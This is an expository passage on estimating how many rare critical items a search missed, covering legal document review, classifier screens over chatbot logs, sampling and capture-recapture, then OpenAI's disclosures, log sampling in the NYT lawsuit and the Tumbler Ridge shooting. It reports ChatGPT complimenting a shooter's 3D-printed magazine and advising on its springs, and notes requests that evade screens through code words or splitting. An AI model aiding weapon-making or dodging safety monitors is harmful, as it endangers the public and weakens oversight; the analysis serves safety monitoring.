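The 1985 test offers some support, since recall was 48% for vital documents and 20% for all relevant documents, although the true gap may be smaller. The advantage was limited to vital documents. When Blair combined them with satisfactory documents, recall was 25%, not significantly better than for all relevant documents. If a review had a 48% chance of finding each of five decisive documents, independently of the others, it would find all five less than 3% of the time.

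In 2016, Cormack and Grossman compared the target, knee and budget methods of stopping a simulated review, using 84 research topics for which assessors had separately marked relevant and highly relevant documents. The budget method continues until reviewers have read about as much as the target method would require and responsive documents have also become scarce. The table shows each method's typical shortfall from 100% recall, calculated by squaring each topic's shortfall, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

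| Stopping method | Typical shortfall, relevant documents | Typical shortfall, highly relevant documents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 8.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Knee | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Budget | 0.07 points | 0.11 points |

Two of the three methods did better on highly relevant documents. The exception, the budget method, missed almost nothing of either kind. Critics had suggested that technology-assisted review reaches high recall by finding marginal documents at the expense of important ones. Cormack and Grossman say that these results don't support that, but that the experiment is too small for firm conclusions. These reviews also found nearly everything, which leaves little room for a gap, so they don't show what happens in a review that stops at 80% recall.

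A harder problem is that "highly relevant" may not mean decisive. Blair observes that relevance judgements usually measure whether a document is on topic, whereas he and Maron wanted to know whether it was useful to the lawyers. A long engineering report on the defect is highly relevant, but it may contain nothing new to either side. An email asking a colleague to delete the test results is hardly about the defect. Software that ranks by topic should do well on the report, but that doesn't show it will find the email.

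Copies and replies give a review more chances to find what a decisive email says. If two replies quote the email, and the review had an independent 80% chance of finding each of the three messages, it would miss all three only 0.8% of the time. With three such chances for each of the five decisive documents, the chance of finding all five would rise from 33% to 96%. The actual gain is smaller because the chances aren't independent. A model that gives an email a low score because of its wording will give an exact copy the same score. Replies help more because they add new words, though a reply to an evasive email may be just as evasive. Parties also often hand over an email and its attachments together, so both may be handed over even if the review finds only one.

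People can notice gaps as well. A witness may mention a meeting for which nobody has produced the minutes, or the other side may have its own copy of a letter. This works best for facts that several people know and are willing to discuss, so a manager's private admission is unlikely to come to light this way. The lawyers in the 1985 study had worked on their case from the beginning, and one of the paralegals had helped to set up the database, yet none of them suspected how much was missing. Blair and Maron point out that people are far better at recognising a document they see than at remembering one they don't. When the researchers secretly sent the lawyers documents they had already graded, their grades were almost perfectly consistent.

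A party can also reply that the law doesn't require a perfect search. Grossman and Cormack describe the duty as covering relevant documents that a party can find and produce without disproportionate burden and cost, although lawyers still argue about what makes a process or a result reasonable. A company that ran a sound review may have done its duty even if the manager's email is still in the discard pile. This is a good defence against an accusation of misconduct, but it doesn't make the email less likely to be there. It also does little to help lawyers who are searching their own client's records for a document that would win the case. The 1985 lawyers were in that position, which is why they asked for every vital document.

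### Failing a review over one important document

One remedy is to make a review fail its elusion test if the sample contains even one highly important document, however good the recall estimate. Such a failure deserves attention because one decisive document in a sample of 1,500 suggests about 640 in the pile of 960,000, and even the lower end of the 95% interval is about 16.

Passing the rule means much less. Assuming the reader recognises every decisive document, the table gives the chance that the sample contains at least one and the review therefore fails.

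| Decisive documents in the pile of 960,000 | Chance of failing with a sample of 1,500 | Chance of failing with a sample of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 100 | 14% | 22% |
| 500 | 54% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 99% |

The rule is effective at catching a review that missed hundreds of decisive documents, but few lawsuits depend on that many. A review that missed three would pass more than 99 times in 100. Calling the rule "zero tolerance" could therefore mislead people who don't know the sample size.

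A strict rule also magnifies the effect of mistakes about importance. If a reader wrongly calls one ordinary document in 1,000 highly important, a review that missed nothing decisive would fail 78% of the time on a sample of 1,500. A second reader can remove most of these false alarms, but both readers will know that one mark can send the whole team back to work, and they may become more reluctant to call a document highly important.

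Grossman and Cormack propose a softer response. If the check turns up a substantial number of novel or important documents, the team adds them to the training examples and resumes the review. This would also make sense after a single important find, since the software may then locate others like it. But a sample of the usual size will rarely include even one. Searches aimed at places where such documents are likely to be have a better chance of finding one, though they can't support the same statistical claims.

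### Scoring the loss instead of setting a pass mark

Cormack and Grossman question the pass mark itself. With a mark of 70%, a recall of 69% is a failure and 71% is a success, although the two reviews are practically the same, and a team gains nothing by going on to 95%. They borrow an alternative from quality engineering, where Genichi Taguchi had argued for penalties that grow with the distance from the ideal:

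loss = (1 − recall)²

A recall of 90% gives a loss of 0.01, 80% gives 0.04 and 60% gives 0.16, so doubling the shortfall quadruples the loss. For the same average recall, a consistent method also has a lower average loss. A method that always achieves 80% has an average loss of 0.04, while one that alternates between 60% and 100% has an average loss of 0.08.

On its own, this formula is as blind to importance as recall is. In the invented lawsuit, finding or missing all five decisive documents would change the loss by only about 0.0002. Cormack and Grossman therefore extend it to several categories, which could be grades of relevance or subtopics. Each category i has its own recall and a weight α_i, and the weights add up to one:

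loss = Σ α_i (1 − recall_i)²

They suggest that equal weights will often do, because these give documents in rare categories more influence. Suppose the lawyer uses two equally weighted categories, all responsive documents and decisive documents. The review found 80% of the responsive documents and 40% of the decisive ones, so its loss is (0.04 + 0.36)/2, or 0.20. A review with the same overall recall that found all five decisive documents would have a loss of 0.02. With these categories, the formula improves on a pass mark, under which the two reviews look identical.

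The formula still doesn't fit what the lawyer needs. Missing one decisive document out of five adds 0.02 to the loss, about the same as missing 830 more responsive documents. Missing the fifth after the other four adds 0.18. The first missing document adds the least, but in court it may be the one that decides the case. The lawyer could choose another formula, such as one that jumps to the maximum loss as soon as any decisive document is missing. Cormack and Grossman's framework allows this, since they treat an ordinary pass mark as a special case of a loss function, but such a formula would bring back the kind of threshold they want to avoid.

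They also say that the choice of weights isn't critical. That may be true for subtopics of similar importance, but not here. If the lawyer added eight more subtopics and kept the weights equal, the decisive documents' share of the total weight would drop from a half to a tenth. A subtopic that nobody had thought of beforehand would not be in the formula.

The greatest obstacle is measurement. Cormack and Grossman calculated their losses on research collections with labeled relevant documents, so they could count what each method missed. That makes a weighted loss useful for choosing software before a lawsuit begins. But in a live review, someone has to estimate recall for decisive documents from a sample of the discard pile. In the example, the true loss for that category is 0.36, but a sample of 1,500 will almost always contain none of the three missed documents, so the estimated recall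 will be two out of two and the estimated loss zero. In nearly all other cases, the sample will contain one missed document, which counts as 640 in the pile, and the estimated loss will be 0.99.

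## Screening every record, then sampling what the screen passed over

Random samples rarely contain critical items, so the usual approach is to run a cheap screen over every record, have people read whatever it flags, and sample the rest. Doctors often screen first too. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the definitive test for a disease may be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone, so patients take a cheaper test first, and its result mostly determines who gets the definitive one. People who test negative seldom get it, so it is hard to know how many cases the cheaper test missed. The same problem arises with screens for documents and conversations.

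### A million flags for ninety conversations

In the invented log, 100 of the one billion conversations are catastrophic. Suppose the screen has a sensitivity of 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It then flags

0.9 × 100 = 90 catastrophic conversations

0.001 × 999,999,900 ≈ 1,000,000 harmless ones

Only about one flagged conversation in 11,000 is catastrophic, even though a flagged conversation is 900 times more likely to be catastrophic than one picked at random. The chance for a random conversation is one in ten million, so a flagged one is still almost certainly harmless. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in 11 million.

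Someone still has to read the flagged records. O'Halloran and colleagues give 300 a day as the average speed for document reviewers, and at that rate one person would need more than 3,300 working days.

The company can shorten the work with a second stage, usually a slower and more expensive classifier that it runs only on the flagged conversations. The table assumes that all stages have the same error rates and make mistakes independently of each other.

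| | Catastrophic conversations still flagged | Catastrophic conversations missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one stage | 90 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| After two stages | 81 | 19 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| After three stages | 73 | 27 | 1 | nearly all |

With two stages, one person could read every flagged conversation in less than four days. But the second stage can only remove flags, and it removes enough correct ones to nearly double the number of catastrophic conversations that nobody reads.

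### Screens that make the same mistakes

Real classifiers don't make their mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. This gives a company a reason to buy its second stage from a different developer, but the benefit may be small. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied language models judging other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

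Using a different kind of classifier may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised models at scoring texts against criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the cheaper models, and combining the two kinds in stages gained little. The researchers couldn't tell whether the shared errors came from similar training, overly literal reading or unclear criteria. None of these papers tested screens for very rare events, but they give no reason to expect that such screens would make independent errors.

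The second stage's main job is to remove false alarms, and errors it shares with the first stage harm that job most. If the second stage also flags 10% of the conversations that the first stage wrongly flagged, readers get 100,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

In a two-stage screen, shared misses reduce the total loss, because the conversations that the second stage would have missed never reach it. If both stages failed on the same ten conversations, the company would miss ten instead of 19. Shared misses increase the loss when the company runs both screens on the whole log and reads whatever either one flags. Two independent screens with 90% sensitivity would together miss only one of the 100, but would raise about two million false alarms. If the second screen also failed on eight of the ten conversations that the first one missed, the two together would miss eight.

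### What sampling the rest can guarantee

After the first screen, about 999 million conversations remain unflagged, and ten of them are catastrophic. Suppose the company reads a million of these at random. The sample will contain none of the ten 99% of the time. By the rule of three, an empty sample allows up to three catastrophic conversations per million, or about 3,000 in the whole remainder. The company knows that the screen found 90, so it can guarantee a sensitivity of only

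90 / (90 + 3,000) ≈ 3%

The screen caught 90% of the catastrophic conversations, and a sample of a million conversations it had passed over contained none. But that sample is only enough to support the claim that the screen caught at least 3%.

The company would have got the same limit of 3,000 without the screen by sampling a million conversations from the whole log. Finding 90 catastrophic conversations is valuable in itself, but the screen removed only 0.1% of the log, so the rest needs about as large a sample as the whole log would for the same limit.

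A much larger sample would help, but by then it would probably no longer be empty.

| Unflagged conversations read | Missed conversations that an empty sample allows | Guaranteed sensitivity | Chance that the sample is empty if ten are there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,000 | 3% | 99% |
| 10 million | 300 | 23% | 90% |
| 100 million | 28 | 76% | 35% |

The 3% is a lower limit on the screen's sensitivity, which may be far higher. But the company can't tell from the sample whether the screen is good or mediocre. If the screen had found 90 conversations and missed another 90, a sample of a million would still contain none of the missed ones 91% of the time. If the screen missed ten and the sample happened to include one of them, the company would estimate that the screen had missed 999 and had a sensitivity of 8%.

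Medical researchers have run into this problem with real patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. At those rates, there would be about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

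The correction is sound, but it depends on very few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers point to a 2004 study of a self-administered test for human papillomavirus, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study with 32 known missed cases reported 65%, and 25 or 40 missed cases would have changed that only to 68% or 62%.

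They also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. The 95% intervals for a standard measure of the screening test's accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time, and the estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 patients who had all had the definitive test. The number of missed cases found mattered more than the number of patients, and when the cases are catastrophic conversations, the number found will usually be zero.

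### Sampling some records more heavily

The company could read more of the conversations that the screen almost flagged. Suppose nine million conversations scored just below the threshold, and these contain eight of the ten catastrophic conversations that the screen missed. The other 990 million contain two. The company reads one in ten of the first group and one in 10,000 of the second, or 999,000 conversations in all. It has a 57% chance of finding at least one of the ten, compared with 1% for a simple random sample of about the same size.

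Scaling up the raw count of finds would now exaggerate the total, because the near misses are overrepresented. Statisticians correct for this with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. If a record had a chance π of entering the sample, they count it as 1/π records:

estimated total = Σ 1/π_i, summed over the critical items in the sample

A catastrophic conversation among the near misses has a 1 in 10 chance of being sampled and counts as ten when it is, so it adds one to the estimate on average. A catastrophic conversation from the other group has a 1 in 10,000 chance and counts as 10,000, so it also adds one on average. The estimate is therefore right on average however the company distributes its reading, as long as it knows every record's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero.

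Any single estimate can still be far off. Here are some of the possible results when the true number is ten.

| Found among near misses | Found among the rest | Estimated number missed | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 38% |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 10,010 | under 0.01% |

In the last row, one find in the lightly sampled group accounts for 10,000 of the estimated 10,010, and the company would conclude that its screen was useless. Without such rare, enormous estimates, the average estimate would be eight instead of ten, because the two conversations in the larger group would never count.

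Unequal sampling also weakens the guarantee. The company has read only 99,000 of the 990 million low-scoring conversations, so finding nothing there is consistent with up to about 30,000 catastrophic ones, ten times the limit from the simple random sample. Reading more conversations near the threshold makes the company far more likely to find a catastrophic one, but less able to rule out a large number elsewhere.

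The method works well when violations are rare but not extremely so. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses it every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. A post's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from other software. Adding a small constant to the score gives every post some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sample. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high with the risk score as with views alone.

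Relying too heavily on the score makes estimates less precise. In a simulation where 0.5% of posts broke the rules, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few heavily weighted posts can also distort Pinterest's actual estimates, so when an estimate jumps, human experts check the posts that affect it most before the company accepts the change.

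Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues say its samples can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. That precision requires hundreds of violating posts a day. With ten catastrophic conversations among 999 million, a sample usually contains either none, which leaves nothing to weight, or one, which determines the whole estimate.

### A document review that estimates as it goes

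Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, used the same estimator to decide when a document review can stop. In each round, their software ranks the whole collection of N documents and draws some at random. The document at rank r has a chance of selection proportional to

log(N / r)

so reviewers mostly see highly ranked documents, but every document except the very last has some chance. Reviewers label the new documents, the model retrains, and the software calculates each document's chance of having entered the sample in any round so far. From these it estimates the total number of relevant documents. The review stops when the number found reaches the desired share of that total. A more cautious version first adds one standard deviation to the estimate.

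When the goal was to find everything, the cautious version achieved an average recall of 99.9% on 30 medical topics, but reviewers had to read 62.5% of the documents. The knee method reached 99.8% after they had read 29%, but it doesn't estimate how many documents are missing. In another comparison, reading from the top of the ranking found every relevant document after 40% of the collection. At that point, Li and Kanoulas's method had found 85%, but it could estimate the total number of relevant documents to within about 10%. Yang and colleagues add that review managers can't use methods like this if their commercial software doesn't let them change how it selects documents.

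The results were much worse on the Enron emails from the 2010 TREC legal exercise. With a recall goal of 80%, the method stopped at an average recall of 68% on two topics, after reviewers had read 79% of the emails. Reading that many at random would have found more. Li and Kanoulas blame the amount of reading on a shortage of computer memory, which forced them to split the emails into groups of 1,000 and train a separate model on each.

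They also found that the method tends to underestimate the total when the recall goal is 80% or 90%, so reviews stop too soon. They attribute this to unstable early estimates when relevant documents are rare. Another cause may be that their proof that the estimate is right on average treats the chances of selection as fixed, when they actually depend on what reviewers have already found. When a reviewer marks a document as relevant, the retrained model ranks it higher. Its calculated chance of selection then rises and its weight falls, which lowers the estimate.

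### Estimating the total from two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch carry marks. This is called capture-recapture, and it works for records too. If two searches are independent,

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose the company runs a second screen over the whole log, and people read the conversations it flags as well. The first screen found 90 catastrophic conversations. The second found 80, including 72 of the first screen's 90, so it caught 80% of those. If it also caught 80% of all catastrophic conversations, the log contains 80/0.8 = 100. Together the screens found 90 + 80 − 72 = 98, so they missed two.

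That answer is far more useful than the limit of 3,000, and nobody had to read an unflagged conversation to get it. But it assumes that the second screen is as likely to catch a conversation the first one missed as one it found, and the results can't confirm this.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 catastrophic conversations use code words that neither screen recognises. The screens catch the other 80 independently. The first finds 72, the second finds 60, and 54 are the same. The formula gives

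72 × 60 / 54 = 80

Together the screens found 78, so the company concludes that two are missing, when the true number is 22. The coded conversations don't affect any of the three counts. The estimate can also be too high if one screen works best on English conversations and the other on Chinese ones, because they will have few finds in common.

The formula is also unreliable for very small numbers. Suppose two independent searches each find three of the five decisive documents in the lawsuit. If they share one document, which happens 30% of the time, the estimated total is nine. If they share two (60%), the estimate is 4.5, and if they share all three (10%), it is three, which would suggest that nothing is missing.

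Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, built a stopping rule on this idea that needs only one human reviewer. Five programs search the same collection. Four use different learning methods, and the fifth picks documents at random. If a program proposes a document that the reviewer has already labelled for another program, it receives the existing label, and the document counts as found twice. Let f1 be the number of relevant documents that exactly one program has found and f2 the number that exactly two have found. The estimated number that all five missed is

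f1² / (2 × f2)

If many documents were found by only one program, that suggests many others were found by none. In one test, the collection held 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant. After 500 labels, the programs had found 92 of the relevant documents, 40 of which were found by one program and 33 by two. The formula estimates that 40²/(2 × 33), or about 24, were missed, for a total of about 116 relevant documents, with a 95% interval of 103 to 145.

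Bron and colleagues tested the rule on 94 collections, each with 30 different sets of starting documents. The cautious version stops once recall would meet the goal even if the true total were at the upper end of the interval. With a goal of 95%, its recall averaged 95.9% after reviewers had read 40% of the documents, but it met the goal in only 70% of runs. If the upper end of a 95% interval were a reliable stopping point, that share should have been at least 95%. Li and Kanoulas's method met the goal in 89% of runs, but reviewers had to read 74% of the documents.

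In the same tests, the target method performed as its inventors promised. It achieved at least 70% recall in 97% of runs, the same rate the formula gives for ten sampled documents. It found every relevant document in only 19% of runs.

None of Bron and colleagues' programs changes its behaviour when another finds a document, so they argue that the programs search independently. But the four trained programs all use the same kind of word counts, so a document with unusual vocabulary will be hard for all of them to find. The formula allows some documents to be harder to find than others, but then it gives only a lower limit on the total, and claiming that few documents are missing requires an upper limit. Every collection in these tests also contained at least ten relevant documents, so we can infer little from the results about a search for five decisive ones.

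### Planting known cases

The company can also measure its screen's sensitivity by planting cases it wrote itself. Suppose it hides 100 invented catastrophic conversations in the log and the screen flags 90 of them. The screen's sensitivity for conversations like these is then between 82% and 95%, with 95% confidence. The company could not get a range this narrow from a sample of a million unflagged conversations. If the screen also flags 90 real catastrophic conversations, dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 real ones in the log. This is capture-recapture, with the planted conversations serving as the marked animals.

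The test's accuracy depends on how closely the planted conversations resemble the real ones. If the company's staff write only plain requests, while 20 of the 100 real conversations use code words, the screen will still flag 90 of the planted ones. It will find 72 of the real ones, so the company will estimate that the log holds 80. The target method avoids this problem because its hidden test documents are real ones drawn at random, so they include the hard kinds in roughly the right proportions. But catastrophic conversations are far too rare in this log for anyone to collect ten that way.

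Planting is more useful for finding specific weaknesses than for estimating the total. The company can write the same dangerous request in plain English, in Finnish, in code words and as part of a story, then see which versions the screen misses. It can also plant conversations among the flagged ones to test whether readers recognise them. In a lawsuit, lawyers would have to keep a list of the planted emails and remove them before handing over the documents.

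### Searching where a theory points

Someone with a specific idea about what is missing can search far more efficiently than by sampling at random. Suppose the lawyer in the invented lawsuit thinks the manager confided in his deputy during the two weeks after a failed safety test. The discard pile contains 400 emails between them from that period. If she gives her theory a 30% chance of being right, reading those emails gives her a 30% chance of finding a decisive one, assuming she recognises it. Reading a random sample of 400 from the pile would give her a 0.125% chance.

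Good theories often come from documents that someone has already found. Blair and Maron, for example, followed one name for a technical problem to the next. They also noticed euphemisms, so a searcher might look for evasive phrases near the date of an accident. An analyst searching the conversation log might suspect that someone has split a dangerous request across many harmless-looking conversations. A screen that scores each conversation separately could miss all of them, but reading everything from one suspicious account might reveal the pattern.

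If the lawyer finds nothing in the 400 emails, she can discard that theory, but she has learned almost nothing about the other 959,600 documents. Even if she finds a decisive document, she still doesn't know how many remain.

The methods therefore do different jobs, as the example of the conversation log shows.

| Method | Catastrophic conversations found | Information about how many remain | What it depends on |
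|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, with people reading its flags | 90 of 100 | None | The screen and readers recognising them |
| Random sample of a million unflagged conversations | None, 99% of the time | Upper bound, about 3,000 if empty | A random draw and accurate reading |
| Heavier sampling near the threshold | At least one, 57% of the time | An estimate, but a looser bound | Known chances of selection and accurate reading |
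| Two screens compared | 98 of 100 | An estimate of two | Independent screens |
| Planted conversations | None directly | An estimate through the screen's sensitivity | Planted cases that resemble real ones |
| Search based on a theory | Depends on the theory | None beyond the place searched | A correct theory |

A company that mainly wants to find catastrophic conversations should spend most of its effort on screens and specific theories, and use planted cases to improve both. It should still read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because its screens, planted cases and theories may all miss the same kind of conversation. If they missed 20,000 such conversations, a random sample of 300,000 would contain about six of them.

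## What companies can say about dangerous AI conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly active users, and the share of all messages, that show signs of serious mental distress. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny percentage of users is a lot of people.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, if there are 800 million users | Share of messages |
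|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The suicide percentage for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

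### Conditions common enough to estimate

Sampling error is a minor problem at these rates. A random sample of a million users would contain about 700 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and chance would shift that number by only about 7% either way.

Mistakes by the detection system matter more. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. If the system wrongly marked one user in 5,000, those mistakes would account for 160,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. If it also missed half of the real cases, the true total would be 800,000, twice the remaining 400,000. OpenAI published neither error rate, so its estimate could be much too high or much too low. It is still good evidence that the number is far more than a few hundred.

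A single estimate can't show whether the problem is growing. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* discusses an essay by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who criticised the company for publishing its rates without earlier ones for comparison. OpenAI did report a change in ChatGPT's responses, estimating that an update had reduced undesirable ones in real conversations by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject.

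In a separate test of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The 27% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT used to respond badly to most people in distress. The standard for an acceptable response is also somewhat uncertain, because the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

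A company also has to think to look for a problem before it can measure it. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for things like fraud and influence operations, and nobody was yet searching conversations for psychological distress. Some harm is hard to recognise from the conversation alone. The Observer describes a man whose doctors now believe that long chatbot use caused his psychotic episode. He had suspected the chatbot himself, but it took months for anyone else to make the connection.

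Anthropic has published similar studies of its chatbot, Claude. In one from January 2026, its researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations by whether Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, with higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At a rate of one in 1,000, the sample would still contain 1,500 severe cases, which is plenty for estimating how often they occur.

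Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in bulk, protects privacy by grouping similar conversations and showing researchers descriptions of the groups. It leaves out groups with too few conversations or users. This is a sensible way to study common behaviour, but it would hide a catastrophic conversation that resembled no other.

OpenAI's method has a different problem with very rare events. If ten of its 800 million weekly users were planning a mass killing, wrongly flagging one user in 5,000 would hide them among 160,000 false alarms. Investigators might still find some of the ten, but the company couldn't say how many there were.

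### Twenty million logs out of tens of billions

A copyright lawsuit has forced OpenAI to give outsiders a large random sample of conversations. The New York Times and other publishers claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they wanted to search its logs for examples. They asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

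In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, which the publishers disputed. Wang reasoned that conversations without copied text could also be relevant. OpenAI relies on fair use, which in American law permits some copying without a licence, and ordinary conversations may help show what people use ChatGPT for and whether it competes with newspapers. She also found the request proportionate, because the sample was less than 0.05% of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had kept and a court order restricted who could see it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

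There is also a statistical reason for handing over the whole sample. If the publishers had received only the conversations that OpenAI's search selected, they couldn't have checked what the search had missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that examining only the records a search retrieved can't establish a useful upper limit on how many relevant ones it missed.

The 99.99% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. If it were exactly right, 2,000 of the 20 million conversations would be relevant, and at the same rate, 40 billion logs would contain four million.

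The table compares samples from 40 billion logs, the smallest total consistent with Wang's 0.05%. It includes a sample of 5 million because a court in California chose that number in a similar lawsuit by music publishers against Anthropic. The last two columns cover a much rarer kind of conversation, and their figures hold only if the search recognises every example in the sample.

| Logs in the sample | Relevant logs if the rate is one in 10,000 | Margin of error in that number | Cases that an empty search still allows | Chance of including at least one of 100 cases |
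|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 500 | 9% | 24,000 | 1% |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 4% | 6,000 | 5% |
| 120 million | 12,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 26% |

Twenty million logs are plenty for conversations as common as one in 10,000, and OpenAI's offer was reasonable. But if someone searched all 20 million for catastrophic conversations and found none, the full collection could still contain about 6,000. If it contained 100, the sample would probably include none.

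The publishers also have an easier search than a safety team, because they own the articles and can use software to look for long matching passages. A safety team has no list of all the ways someone might ask for help with a weapon.

The items in the Anthropic sample were also smaller, since each was one prompt with its answer, whereas OpenAI's logs were whole conversations. OpenAI argued, fairly, that this made its disclosure more intrusive, but whole conversations are also more useful because a single answer may make little sense without the messages before it.

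### Logs that no sample can reach

In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would normally have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete those conversations. If so, the surviving logs would contain too few of them, and taking a bigger sample of the logs wouldn't help. People planning a crime might also be especially likely to delete their conversations.

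The order to keep new logs lasted until September 2025. It didn't apply to ChatGPT's business and education versions, or to software companies whose agreements with OpenAI prevent it from storing their data. Any estimate from the sample leaves out conversations in those products and those that OpenAI had deleted before the order. Some AI models also run on people's own computers, where the models' makers keep no logs.

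The date of a conversation also matters. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. Copying should have been more common then. A random sample that spans the periods before and after the filter gives an average rate, which could be far too low for the earlier period. A safety team that wants to know what an earlier model did therefore needs a separate sample of that model's conversations.

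### An account that OpenAI flagged and closed

A company can find a dangerous conversation and still fail to prevent the harm. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. People at OpenAI reviewed and closed the account, but the company didn't tell the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

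O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. Some employees had disagreed at the time. About a dozen had discussed alerting the police before management decided against it, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

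*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a more damaging account from victims and their families, who allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this and said that the head of that team had no part in the decision. One complaint makes the allegation of overruling "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. It is therefore much less certain than the failure to refer the matter to the police, which OpenAI admits.

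The word "imminent" probably mattered a lot. The attack came eight months after OpenAI closed the account, so even a reviewer who had correctly predicted it might not have called it imminent. Requiring imminence avoids many needless police visits, but it excludes people who plan slowly.

A referral to the police might not have prevented the killings. Local police already knew of Van Rootselaar, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But they could have combined what they knew with the conversations, which only OpenAI had.

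She also opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but O'Leary says the company discovered this account only after the authorities released her name. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes some of the later conversations. In September 2025, she uploaded a photograph of a large magazine she had made with a 3D printer, and ChatGPT complimented the print. About six weeks later, it gave her advice on the magazine's springs. OpenAI's letter doesn't explain whether the automated system missed these conversations, which would call for a better screen, or flagged them without anyone connecting them to the closed account, which would call for better tracking of banned users.

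Another lawsuit describes a failure at the review stage. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's system flagged her former partner's account for "mass casualty weapons". OpenAI suspended the account, then restored it after a human review. She also reported him to the company. Police later arrested him, and his charges included communicating bomb threats.

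### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI had reasons for caution besides protecting itself. Mint, relaying another Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 where staff reviewed about ten cases to decide when to contact the police. The investigators wanted to contact them far more often. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company has said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

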